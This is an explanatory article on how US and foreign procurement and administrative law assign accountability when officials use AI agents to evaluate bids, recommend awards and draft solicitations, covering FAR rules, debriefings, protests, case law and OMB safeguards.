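# Accountability for AI agents in public procurement and administrative decisions

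## How governments buy and decide, and who must account for it

Public procurement is how government bodies buy goods, services and construction from outside suppliers. These bodies also make administrative decisions, which are rulings about particular people and firms, such as granting a license, stopping a benefit or refusing a grant. In both kinds of work, an official is legally in charge of the decision and is expected to be able to defend it. Public bodies now give parts of this work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out several steps of a task with limited human direction and are usually built on a language model.

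Suppose a federal agency wants a contractor to run its computer help desk, and three companies bid. An AI agent reads the bids, lists the strengths and weaknesses of each, and drafts an evaluation and recommendation. The official in charge, short of staff and close to a deadline, reads the draft, notices nothing wrong and signs it. One of the losing companies then asks why it lost. The official can repeat the draft's criticism of that company's staffing plan, but may not know why the agent treated the plan as a weakness, or whether the bid contains the passage the criticism relies on.

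Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, imagines nearly the same scene in *Abdicated Judgment*. She adds that a vendor may control the tool's design and training data, and that its license terms may prevent the agency from examining either. The official can then recite the ratings but cannot show how anyone weighed quality against price. No federal acquisition rule yet covers the use of AI in evaluating bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). The ordinary procurement rules therefore determine what the official owes the losing company.

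### The steps of a purchase and the officials responsible

American federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Its Part 15 covers negotiated procurement, in which companies submit proposals and the agency may bargain over them before it chooses. Part 15 is being rewritten. The old text is still codified in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.3* (2026), but Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, told buyers at the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to follow an overhauled text instead from November 3, 2025. Virtually all agencies have adopted the overhaul's interim texts, according to Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). On September 18, 2026, the council that writes the regulation proposed making the new Part 15 permanent but gave no date for a final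 rule. The main roles are the same in the old and new texts, which the law firm Crowell & Moring has compared line by line.

A purchase starts from a need, in this example a working help desk. The contracting officer has legal authority to enter into, administer and end contracts for the government. The contracting officer also serves as the source selection authority, the official who chooses the winning bid, unless the head of the agency appoints someone else. Before the agency invites bids, the source selection authority assembles a team with contracting, legal, logistics and technical expertise and approves the plan for choosing among the bids.

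The agency then issues a solicitation, a document that states what it wants to buy and how it will choose. The agency must disclose in it which factors will affect the award and how much each one matters. It must also state whether all the factors other than price, combined, matter significantly more than price, about the same, or significantly less. The source selection authority must ensure that the parts of the solicitation are consistent, so that, for example, the instructions to bidders ask for the information the evaluators will need.

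Once the solicitation is out, companies send their questions to the contracting officer, who also controls communication with them after the bids arrive. The officer may ask a company to clear up an ambiguity or a clerical error, but the company may not use that request to repair a bid that fails a requirement.

The team, often called an evaluation board, must assess each bid solely on the factors in the solicitation. Where quality counts as well as price, it assesses strengths, deficiencies, significant weaknesses and risks. Each such recorded judgment, together with its basis, is a finding. A deficiency is a failure to conform to a material requirement, which an evaluator can often settle by checking the bid. Weakness is defined far more loosely, as a flaw that raises the risk of poor performance. Vernon Edwards, in *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15* (2025), objects that "flaw"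 in this definition means "goodness knows what". Two competent evaluators can read the same staffing plan and disagree about whether it has a weakness, so a doubtful finding of this kind may look normal, whoever drafted it.

If the agency plans to negotiate, the contracting officer selects the proposals best suited to negotiation, a group known as the competitive range. The officer must raise any deficiencies or significant weaknesses with each company in that group and let each one still in contention revise its proposal. Under Defense Department procedures that Edwards quotes, the evaluation board prepares the notices of these problems, and the contracting officer must document the outcome of each. Companies outside the competitive range are eliminated, so a wrong finding can end a company's bid well before the agency picks a winner.

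The board advises the source selection authority, who makes the choice. Under *Subpart 2015.3* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procurement rules, for example, a panel reports its recommendation, and the contracting officer reviews it before making the selection. Across the government, the choice must represent the source selection authority's independent judgment, meaning that the official weighs the matter personally rather than merely adopting another's conclusion. The codified Federal Acquisition Regulation lets the official use reports and analyses prepared by others. The contracting officer then awards the contract.

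Within three days of the award the contracting officer must notify the losing bidders, name the winner and state in general terms why each losing proposal failed. A company that asks in writing within three days of that notice receives a debriefing, if practicable within another five. The contracting officer chairs it, and the people who conducted the evaluation must support it. They have to cover:

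- the significant weaknesses or deficiencies in the company's own bid;
- the overall price and technical rating of both winner and loser, and any ranking of the bidders;
- a summary of the rationale for the award;
- reasonable answers to relevant questions about whether the agency followed its own procedures.

In a debriefing, agency officials may not go through a rival's bid point by point. For defense contracts above $100 million, the agency must also disclose the written selection decision, with other companies' confidential information blacked out. In the help-desk example, the quality of the debriefing depends on whether anyone in the room had checked the agent's criticism of the staffing plan before the official signed.

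A company that is still dissatisfied can file a bid protest, which is a formal challenge to a solicitation or an award. It can file with the agency itself, the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims. The agency then has to defend what its officials did, largely from the documents they had before them at the time.

### Weighing quality against price

The best-value tradeoff requires most of the judgment in such a purchase. Suppose Company A asks $10 million for the help desk, and the board rates its bid acceptable. Company B asks $11.5 million and is rated good because it will staff the desk overnight. Company C asks $14 million and gets the top rating because it will staff the desk overnight and handle urgent faults faster. The source selection authority has to consider whether overnight staffing is worth an extra $1.5 million, and whether faster handling of urgent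 faults is worth a further $2.5 million.

Under the tradeoff approach, the agency does not have to choose the lowest price or the highest rating. The benefits of a more expensive bid must justify the extra cost. The official does not have to put a dollar value on night cover but must write down why it is worth paying for. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether to choose B or C, so a reviewer has no grounds to object to B only because they would have chosen C.

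Suppose that Company A did offer night cover, on a page that the agent missed. The agency has paid $1.5 million for something it could have bought at the lower price. Nobody could discover the mistake by reading the evaluation alone. They would have to check A's bid.

Other approaches leave less room for judgment, and the same mistake has different effects under each. In a lowest-price, technically acceptable purchase, the agency takes the cheapest bid that meets the minimum requirements and makes no tradeoffs. Outside the Defense Department, an agency may buy this way only where, among other conditions, it expects to need little or no subjective judgment to judge the bids. If night cover were a minimum requirement, the missed page would disqualify A. An agency may also announce that it will take the highest-rated bid at any fair and reasonable price, moving to the next only if the price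 fails that test. A strength credited by mistake can then decide the award, because once the agency accepts the top bid's price, it does not consider lower-rated bids, even much cheaper ones.

### What it means to account for a decision

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An observer can test whether a given arrangement meets this definition. People also use the word more loosely, for almost anything good in government, from openness to courtesy.

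Bovens holds that openness alone does not meet this definition, because published information may not reach anyone whose job is to examine it. An agency that announces on its website that it uses an AI agent to read bids has been open, but it has not yet accounted for any award. Some scholars consider reporting, justifying and debating enough for accountability, but Bovens requires at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is only volunteering information. The forum need not impose the sanction itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it. Bovens also counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision as a sanction. This power matters most to a losing bidder, who usually wants the award reopened and has little interest in seeing an official disciplined.

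An official who decides with an agent's help therefore has three duties. The first is to give reasons, which follows from the obligation to explain and justify. The reasons must be detailed enough for the people affected to understand the decision and for a court to review it. The second is to keep records, because the forum reviews conduct after the fact and can question only what has left a trace. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 4.8* requires contract files to contain a complete history of the transaction, partly so that reviewers and investigators can use them. The third is to submit to review, because the forum has the power to question, judge and attach consequences.

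An official can meet one of these duties and fail another. An agency that saved all of the agent's output would have an ample record of what the tool produced but, as Tillipman points out, might still be unable to show why that output reflects anyone's reasoned judgment. The agent cannot fill this gap, because software cannot owe an explanation or face consequences if the explanation fails. The actors Bovens has in mind are officials and organizations, which can do both, so the official who signed and the agency that employs that official still owe the explanation.

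### Benefits and licenses

The same duties apply outside procurement. The Court of Federal Claims reviews contract awards under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. According to Tillipman, that standard requires the agency to connect the facts it found to the choice it made. Courts apply the same standard to many other federal decisions.

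When a haulage company applies to a federal regulator for an operating license, an AI agent might compare the application with the company's safety history and draft a refusal for an official to sign. The Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency, with narrow exceptions, to state briefly its grounds for denying a written application. The official should also keep the safety records the agent consulted, because an appeal body or a court may want to check whether they belong to this company or to another with a similar name. State benefit programs and foreign governments work under their own statutes, but a person whose disability payment stops also needs a reason for the decision, a record of the evidence behind it and somewhere to take a complaint.

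Unlike in procurement, an official deciding on a license application applies conditions to one case and has no rival bids to compare. The person affected is also often in a weaker position than a bidder. A company that has lost a contract worth millions has a commercial motive to protest and can usually pay a lawyer. Someone who has lost a benefit may have only the decision letter to go on, and if the letter is vague, a mistake in the file will probably go uncorrected.

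### How an agent differs from older automated systems

Governments used software in these decisions long before language models, and George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) warns against treating the different kinds as the same. A rule-based program applies conditions that a person wrote in advance. It might flag a bid that exceeds the page limit or lacks an attachment, and anyone who doubts the result can check the bid against the rule. A statistical model learns patterns from past cases and uses them to sort or score new ones, for example by estimating how likely a benefit claim is to be fraudulent. An official may struggle to explain why a claim scored 0.8 and not 0.3, but the score is only a number, so a person still has to write the reasons for the decision.

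An agent also drafts the reasons. Its text has the vocabulary and layout of an experienced board's report, whether or not the bids support it. A finding whose basis the model invented reads just like a sound one. Tillipman expects hurried officials to accept such polished text too readily, which is an instance of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on an automated system).

An agent's output can also vary between runs. A language model builds text piece by piece, and the system commonly picks each piece at random from several likely options. Given the same bids and instructions, an agent may report a weakness in one run and none in the next. According to George Mason University, a losing company may reasonably ask whether the agency evaluated all bidders consistently. Running the agent again during a protest will not answer that question, because the second run may differ from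 the first, so the agency needs the output that its officials used.

The third difference is that an agent performs several steps, each building on the last. It may extract the staffing details from three bids, put them in a table, compare the rows, propose ratings and draft the recommendation. If it misses Company A's page on night cover, the omission carries through to the table, the rating and the recommendation. A rule-based program can also chain steps, but its programmer fixed their order beforehand, whereas an agent may decide which document to open next as it works. An official who sees only the final draft is unlikely to find where the error occurred.

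Tillipman acknowledges that source selection authorities have always relied on people whose minds they cannot inspect, and that courts do not ask for every step of an official's thinking. But Tillipman argues that an official can question human evaluators, ask them to clarify or reconsider a judgment, and call on them to defend it later. An official can question an agent too, but its answer is newly generated text that may not match whatever produced the original finding, so it is safer to check the finding by looking for the relevant page in the bid.

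## Deciding which tasks an agent may be given

Before the bids arrive, an agency has to decide what its agent will do, because that choice determines what officials must later check and defend. A program that files attachments and a program that picks the winner may both count as AI, so a single policy on "AI in procurement" gives officials little guidance. Tasks are easier to sort by how much of an official's legal authority each involves. The table shows five levels of use, with the help-desk purchase as the example.

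| Level | What the agent does | Legal authority involved |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical help | Files the three bids, copies their prices into a table, summarizes them | None, as long as officials still read the bids |
| Compliance checking | Reports that a bid lacks a form or breaks the page limit | Little in the check itself, but only the contracting officer may reject the bid |
| Draft findings | Proposes that Company A's staffing plan is a weakness and writes the reasons | The evaluation board's judgment on the solicitation's factors |
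| Recommended award | Ranks the bids and argues that night cover is worth $1.5 million | The source selection authority's independent judgment |
| Award with no person deciding | Picks the winner and issues the contract | The contracting officer's power to bind the government |

An agent can pass through several of these levels in one run, for example by copying prices at the start and ranking companies at the end. The agency therefore has to decide where the agent stops and a person takes over.

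### Clerical help and compliance checks

The argument for clerical help is that it saves time. In its list of AI uses, updated in April 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) estimates that entering data into one of its contracting systems takes 45 minutes to an hour per contract. It is developing a tool that it hopes will cut this time by 80%.

The U.S. Army's *5109.103 Policy* already directs contracting officials to use software at this level, a bot called DORA (Determination of Responsibility Assistant). Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer must determine that the company is "responsible", meaning roughly that it has the resources and the record to perform the contract. According to the Federal Acquisition Institute's *Determination of Responsibility Assistant (DORA) Bot*, DORA takes screenshots from two public websites with information on contractors and copies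 the results into a standard memo. About 8,000 contracting professionals use it. An Army article on DVIDS, the military's news service, classes DORA as process automation, which repeats an existing procedure, and distinguishes it from language models. The official still makes the determination and can check DORA's memo against the same two websites.

A summary is harder to check than a copied record. George Mason University describes a hypothetical cybersecurity purchase with twenty bids of several hundred pages each, in which a language model summarizes the bids for the evaluators. One losing company protests that its summary left out important technical advantages described deep in its bid. An evaluator who worked mainly from the summaries would have had no reason to look for them. Even clerical use puts confidential bids into a vendor's system, so the agency needs to know whether the vendor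 keeps them or trains models on them.

Officials may also use a clerical tool for more serious work than its designers intended. PubKGroup's *GSA Has a New Bot to Automate Pre-Award Research* reports that GSA's acting administrator announced CODY, a bot for pre-award research, and said it had already played a part in canceling a contract. Canceling a contract takes far more legal authority than looking up a company, so an agency needs to approve each use of a tool separately.

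Compliance checking suits software because a person can usually confirm the result in minutes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) produces about 10,000 contract documents a year, and its reviewers have often found wrong or missing clauses. The IRS's *Contract Clause Review Tool* (2025), a privacy assessment, describes a program that has searched these documents with fixed rules since 2017. The program flags a contract if its wording suggests that the work involves personal data but it has no Privacy Act clauses. The IRS expects to add AI to the rules. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs a similar tool that predicts whether technology solicitations lack required language. Agencies validate its predictions, and GSA staff review a random sample by hand each month, according to GSA's *AI use case inventory* (2025). Both tools examine the government's own paperwork, so officials can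 often correct an error before a company loses a contract because of it.

CALI, short for Contract Acquisition Lifecycle Intelligence, was GSA's attempt to apply such checks to bids. A contracting officer would send it the solicitation and all the proposals. CALI would then check each proposal's format, forms, formal statements by the bidder about itself, and compliance with the solicitation's requirements. Evaluators would review the results before submitting final ones. Format and forms are matters of fact, but compliance may require judgment. It is easy to verify that a bid contains a staffing plan, but someone has to judge whether the plan provides "adequate" night cover. A tool sold as a compliance checker can therefore produce draft findings on questions of judgment without anyone having decided that it should.

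CALI provides no evidence of how well this works in a live purchase. GSA's December 2024 inventory marked it "Retired" and described it as still in training on sample data, and the list updated in April 2026 omits it. The newer list includes no tool for rating bids. The only tool it classes as agentic AI is meant to handle customers' questions about orders and is not yet in use.

The main danger in compliance checking is that a bidder could be eliminated because the agent wrongly reported a form missing. An agency can limit this risk by having the contracting officer check the bid itself before rejecting it.

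### Draft findings and recommended awards

The IRS has gone further, at least as an experiment. Its *AI Contract Document Toolbox* (2024), another privacy assessment, covers a proof of concept in which staff may upload companies' bids and have a language model draft an evaluation of each vendor's strengths and weaknesses. Employees then review the draft during source selection. The assessment requires human review for accuracy but gives no procedure for it. A company that spots an error is to notify the contracting officer, typically by email. This works for a mistake in a solicitation, which every bidder can read, but does little about a fabricated weakness in an evaluation, because the company will not learn of it before a debriefing.

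A group of AI specialists reports a more ambitious trial in Nextgov's *Agentic AI just proved it can fix federal procurement*. They gave three agents a mock $8.5 million proposal to modernize a fictitious agency's data systems. One agent checked the proposal against the Federal Acquisition Regulation, another checked it against executive orders, and the third evaluated it technically. Each worked independently, searched a curated library of rules and wrote detailed findings with citations. The agents found gaps in the small-business subcontracting paperwork, the security framework details and the cost justification. They also found that the proposal followed the executive orders on AI. The specialists left all final determinations to people.

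The trial shows that agents can produce findings that look useful, but it offers weak support for the article's title. The article doesn't report how many findings were false or missed, or compare the agents with a human board. Because the trial used only one proposal, the agents never had to treat competitors alike, and no choice between companies arose. The group acknowledges that the system needs confidence scores so that reviewers know when to trust a finding, and that the agents could not properly interpret an agency's own departures from the general rules or the tradeoffs in its buying strategy. One of the two writers leads public-sector AI sales at Amazon Web Services, which sells such systems, and the other advises the Department of Transportation on AI.

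The best argument for letting an agent draft findings is that it can compare every page of three long bids with every requirement, which a tired evaluator may not do. But calling something a weakness is a judgment about risk, and the agent's draft determines which risks the board discusses first. Companies also write bids with AI, and Roe and Turnipseed (2026) warn in *Keeping Humans in Command* that officials may end up supervising an exchange between two automated systems, one writing the bids and the other scoring them.

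An agent that recommends an award also compares the bids. Tillipman accepts that AI can help evaluators notice tradeoffs they would otherwise miss. An official could use the recommendation to test a conclusion already reached, but officials with little time are more likely to start from it, and agencies are buying these tools partly to save time. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Procurement Revamp on GSA's To-Do List by December*, GSA wants each contracting officer to handle "a much bigger load". If the agency uses all the time saved to give officers more contracts, they will have none of it left for checking the drafts. The U.S. Army's *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* reports that the Army expected to fund two AI source selection tools in fiscal year 2026.

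*Accelerating the Future* (Novak, Bouffard and Miles, 2025) rates how much oversight procurement tasks need. It assigns low oversight to market research and to matching clauses to contracts, and high oversight to drafting requirements and to deciding whether a price is fair. It describes these ratings as initial estimates that need validation. The low rating for predicting a vendor's success from its past performance looks too lenient, because a board that relied on such a prediction would be handing part of its evaluation to the agent.

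Awarding contracts with no person deciding would be fastest and might be the most uniform. It is easiest to defend where officials have already made the judgment, for example when software reorders printer paper at a price fixed in an existing contract. It is harder to defend for the help-desk bids, because nobody can settle in advance what night cover is worth. Albania has given an AI system the title of minister and a role in public procurement, but in the United States an award with no person deciding would conflict with the rules on who may sign a contract.

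### When the law treats the output as the decision

In the United States, federal agencies appoint people as contracting officers in writing, and only these officers may sign contracts for the government. Since the Supreme Court decided *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* in 1947, anyone dealing with the government has borne the risk that its representative lacked authority. A company that received a contract issued by an AI agent alone could not safely rely on it unless an authorized official later ratified it.

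A related rule reserves "inherently governmental" functions for government employees because these functions are so closely tied to the public interest. In procurement, the Federal Acquisition Regulation counts deciding what to buy, approving evaluation criteria, voting on a source selection board and awarding contracts among them. Roe and Turnipseed read this rule as requiring a person's direct involvement. But the rule was written to stop agencies from hiring contractors for this work, and it does not mention software. George Mason University expects the answer to depend on how an agency arranges its oversight. The agency would be in difficulty if evaluators could not explain the tool's conclusions, or if the tool's recommendations effectively determined the award and human review was only a formality. The rule clearly prevents an agent from casting a vote, but it does not settle how much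 of a voting member's evaluation an agent may write.

British ministers exercise many of their powers through civil servants. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company objected that the minister had not personally considered the order requisitioning its factory. The Court of Appeal held that an official could act in the minister's name, because the minister remained answerable to Parliament. The Carltona doctrine concerns officials whom a minister can select and supervise, and extending it to software would be a large step. When Parliament has wanted computers to make decisions, it has legislated to allow it. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The doctrine does not cover local councils, which need statutory power to delegate.

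In Australia, the question has been whether a decision existed at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a template, and a computer generated a letter telling a taxpayer that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would clear the debt, including interest. The taxpayer paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that the office had never decided to waive the interest, because a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought this requirement outdated because agencies increasingly automate decisions. The ruling let the agency disown a letter on which the taxpayer had relied. Some Australian statutes, including social security law, avoid this problem by treating a computer's decision as the official's own.

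European data protection law restricts automated decisions according to how much the system's output influenced them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then the person must have safeguards, which for decisions based on contract or consent include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

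A December 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice made it much harder for an agency to argue that a human signature takes its decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In that case, SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's fraud score could itself be an automated decision if a benefits officer nearly always follows it.

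The article protects individuals, so a sole trader could invoke it but Company A could not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it, so an authority needs to check the text in force. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced Britain's version with rules that permit more automated decisions, with safeguards, and that depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved.

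Italy's 2023 procurement code protects companies directly. Article 30 encourages contracting authorities to automate their work, with AI where possible, on several conditions. Bidders have the right to know when an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. A person must be able to check, validate or reject the automated decision, and the authority must take steps against discrimination. When it buys such a system, the authority must also secure the source code and documentation, which addresses the problem of vendors refusing to let agencies examine their tools. Italy's 2025 AI law adds that public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions, for which a person remains solely responsible.

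Canada requires more human involvement in decisions with more serious effects. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board last revised in 2025, covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who make them. The directive therefore applies whether or not a tool merely "supports" an official. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that places it at one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, where effects are modest and reversible, the system may decide without a person's direct involvement. At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision. A system might therefore renew a license on its own, but a person would have to decide on a refusal that closes a business.

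### Applying the federal safeguards to a bid-evaluation tool

The closest American equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. It creates a single category of "high-impact" AI. Under the definition quoted in Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, the AI's output must be "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" in certain areas. These include civil rights, privacy, and access to education, housing, credit, employment and other programs, according to ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025). They also include human safety and access to critical government resources. A use can qualify even when a person oversees the decision.

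The OMB memorandum appears to remain in force as issued. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy, lists it as enacted, and agencies were still sorting their uses by risk in August 2026. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management advised that month that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category requiring more scrutiny. Employment is on the OMB memorandum's list, so this advice presumably rests on a distinction between supporting an evaluation and being a principal basis for it.

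An agency could make the same argument about bids, and could add that winning a contract is not on the list. GSA recorded CALI in its 2024 inventory, under an earlier classification, as affecting neither rights nor safety. But an award is legally binding, and if the board adopts an agent's findings nearly unchanged, the output is a principal basis for the award. Whether a contract falls within one of the listed areas is unsettled. It would be prudent for an agency to apply the safeguards either way, because a protest may expose the same failures that they are meant to prevent.

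ML Strategies and Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* summarize most of the minimum practices. For the help-desk agent, they could work as follows:

1. **Testing before use.** The agency runs the agent on finished purchases for which it already has the bids and the board's findings. It counts fabricated findings and missed pages, and repeats each run to see how much the output varies.
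2. **Impact assessment.** Officials record the tool's purpose, the expected benefit, the quality of its data and who could be harmed, such as small companies whose bids look unlike those of past winners. Someone who did not develop the tool reviews the assessment.
3. **Monitoring.** After each purchase, staff count the findings that evaluators corrected. They test again when the vendor changes the model.
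4. **Training.** Evaluators practice on drafts with known errors, including omissions.
5. **Human oversight.** Any board member can reject a finding, and the contracting officer can switch the agent off and still have enough staff and time to finish the evaluation.
6. **Remedies.** Bidders already have debriefings and protests. If the agency uses a similar agent for benefits, it must give claimants a way to reach a person who can reverse the decision.
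7. **Feedback.** The agency asks evaluators and companies what went wrong and changes the tool or its instructions.

If the agent performs badly, OMB requires the agency to have a plan for suspending it until the problem is fixed. If proper mitigation is impossible, the agency must stop using the agent altogether.

Chief AI officers can waive the practices when following them would increase risk or when the agency plans a pilot, according to DLA Piper (2025). A pilot harms nobody if it uses finished purchases, but a company can lose the contract if the pilot uses a live one. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's updated directive goes further, letting the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses. Bidders get limited assurance from these safeguards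 because one official can remove them.

### Whether an agent's draft is like a staff report

Supporters of letting agents draft findings can point out that senior officials have never done all their own analysis. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court required the official who decides to consider the evidence personally, but allowed subordinates to sift and analyze it first. The Court of Federal Claims applied a similar idea to procurement in *ATSC Aviation v. United States* (2019), which Tillipman cites, holding that the selecting official need not repeat the evaluation board's extensive analysis. Agencies also rely on support contractors and pricing software without anyone concluding that these have taken over the decision.

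On this view, it does not matter who or what wrote a draft once an official has tested it. Human analysts also misread bids, copy old language and favor familiar companies. If the official checks the agent's findings against the bids and personally explains why night cover is worth $1.5 million, the record contains everything the law requires. Anyone who would still bar the use of the draft would have to explain why the same words would be acceptable from a junior analyst.

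The opposing argument is that the official relies on more than the analyst's words. When a board member calls a staffing plan weak, someone has read the plan and compared it with experience of how help desks fail. The selecting official may adopt that view because a government employee has exercised the judgment and can answer for it. If an agent wrote the finding and the board passed it on, nobody exercised that judgment. Signing the finding afterward does not make up for this, particularly since people reviewing automated output often miss its errors. The official also sees only the issues that the agent raised, and would not learn about Company A's missed page from the draft.

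Tillipman takes this danger seriously but does not propose a ban. She would require the tool to give reasons a person can read, follow the solicitation's criteria, link each conclusion to the content of the bid, and give evaluators a real ability to question or reject its conclusions. The selecting official must still compare the bids. These conditions keep the sound part of the staff-report argument, but they work only if evaluators know the bids well enough to disagree with the draft.

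An agent's draft is therefore comparable to a staff report only when the people using it have done the reading that staff would normally do to write one. A board member can adopt the agent's wording about Company A's staffing plan and defend it as their own judgment if they have studied the company's bid, but not if they have read only the draft.

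## Drafting a solicitation with an agent

The solicitation sets what the evaluation board may count for or against a bid, so an error in it affects every bidder, and careful evaluation will not correct it. If the help-desk solicitation requires five years' experience with one brand of ticketing software, the board has to mark down a company that lacks it, however well that company runs help desks.

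Solicitations are long and repetitive, so having an agent draft them is appealing. The agency has to state its need, research the market, draft requirements, trace each requirement to a need, set the evaluation criteria, get someone else to review the document, and publish it. An agent can help with most of these steps but can also introduce errors at each.

### From a need to a list of requirements

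Officials should write down the need before anyone looks at a product. For the help desk, the need might be that employees at three sites work nights and cannot get a password reset until morning. An agent can help by counting the overnight calls in the existing desk's logs. Without such records, the agent will produce a statement of need that would suit any agency and is too general to test requirements against.

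Figures of this kind also help if a company protests. In *Intelligence Consulting Enterprise Solutions, Inc* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) let the Army bar bidders for a services program worth up to $50 billion from citing classified contracts as examples of past work. The Army showed that only 3 of 338 awards under one earlier program had required classified work, though it had no such count for about 856 orders under another. It also explained why its offices could not safely receive classified files.

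The next step is market research, in which the agency finds out who sells what it needs and on what terms. An agent can compile a table of suppliers, features and prices in minutes, but it may repeat marketing claims, miss small suppliers or invent a feature. An official should therefore confirm an entry with the company before using it to shape a requirement. The research must also cover alternatives to a favored product. The Department of Agriculture once limited a purchase to Microsoft products and explained at length why it needed them. PubKGroup reports that GAO found the limit unduly restrictive because the department had not addressed whether other companies' products would meet its needs.

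Agents usually draft requirements from an earlier document, and clauses that suited the old purchase can carry over into the new one. A help-desk solicitation drafted from one for a military base, for example, might require security clearances that the new help desk's staff don't need. Local governments already use AI to draft laws from earlier documents. In Kingsland, Georgia, the city manager gave ChatGPT another county's proposed data-center rules and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance*. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute, and the council passed the ordinance less than three months later. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI, told Transformer that she sees public employees using such output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions.

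A model can also invent a standard. It might write that the desk must answer 95% of calls within ten seconds "in line with industry norms" when no such norm exists. The drafter should look up every standard the agent cites and ask where each number came from. People also get numbers wrong when they draft without AI. In a 2026 case that GAO describes, a solicitation counted past projects as similar in size only if they were worth at least $8 million a year. A company protested that the existing contract was worth significantly less than that, and the agency agreed to amend the terms.

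Tracing each requirement to a need catches many of these errors. The drafter lists every requirement beside the need it serves, the evidence for that need and any looser wording the team considered. An agent can format the list, but it should not supply the reasons, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any requirement. If officials cannot match a requirement to a need they have already written down, they should delete the requirement or explain in their own words what they had overlooked.

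### When a requirement is unduly restrictive

A requirement is not unlawful just because it excludes some bidders, as every requirement does. PubKGroup describes a protest in which a company said it was impossible to find a data scientist with the experience the agency demanded. GAO held that the requirement could stand as long as it represented the agency's needs.

The limit comes from a federal statute, which GAO reads as allowing restrictive terms only as far as the agency's actual needs require. If a company challenges a term, the agency must show that the term is reasonably necessary, with an explanation that can "withstand logical scrutiny". The company's disagreement alone does not defeat a reasonable explanation. But according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, if the company proposes a less restrictive way to meet the need, the agency must explain why it requires the stricter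 one.

Two protests against the IRS show why that explanation matters. In 2017 the IRS wanted a machine with a paper feeder that staff could refill while the machine ran, so that production would not stop. Pitney Bowes replied that two feeders would also keep production going. GAO ruled for the company because the IRS had not considered whether such alternatives could meet its needs, according to the law firm Jackson Kelly's *An Old-Fashioned Protest Ground--Unduly Restrictive Requirements--Still Alive and Well*.

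The IRS won in GAO's *FCN Inc* (2026), a dispute about moving some 10,000 virtual machines (computers simulated in software) to a new platform. The solicitation named Nutanix products "or equal" and required disaster recovery without any separately licensed software. FCN called this requirement unnecessary. The IRS answered that updates to separate recovery software could break its compatibility with the platform and threaten the migration. GAO accepted that explanation and the IRS's reasons for three other requirements. FCN also objected that the solicitation listed more than 40 required characteristics without connecting them to the named products. GAO did not rule on this objection because FCN raised it after the deadline for bids.

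This test covers the need for a requirement and largely leaves out the motive for writing it. An official who wants to keep out a particular company can therefore write the exclusion as an ordinary technical requirement, which will probably survive if the agency can give a sound reason for it. GAO is also reluctant to infer favoritism from a solicitation's terms. According to PubKGroup, GAO rejected a company's argument that GSA had shown bias toward a competitor by canceling a solicitation and issuing a looser one.

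An agent makes a disguised exclusion easier to write because it can supply both the neutral wording and a respectable reason for it. It can also exclude companies by accident. If an agent drafts the help-desk requirements from Company C's brochure, the requirements will describe Company C's service even though nobody asked the agent to favor anyone. A reviewer would find no bad motive in the prompts, so reviewers also have to check which companies each requirement excludes.

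### Criteria, review and publication

The evaluation criteria have to match the instructions to bidders. If the criteria give credit for night cover but the instructions don't mention a staffing schedule, only some companies will send one, and the board will be comparing different kinds of bids. An agent that drafts the two parts in separate steps may also use two names for the same thing. The company protesting the Army's services program alleged such a mismatch between "overarching" and "domain-specific" industry codes. GAO found that the terms plainly meant the same thing, but the Army still had to defend them. Once people have settled the content, an agent is well suited to checking for such problems by pairing every instruction with a criterion and reporting any that don't match.

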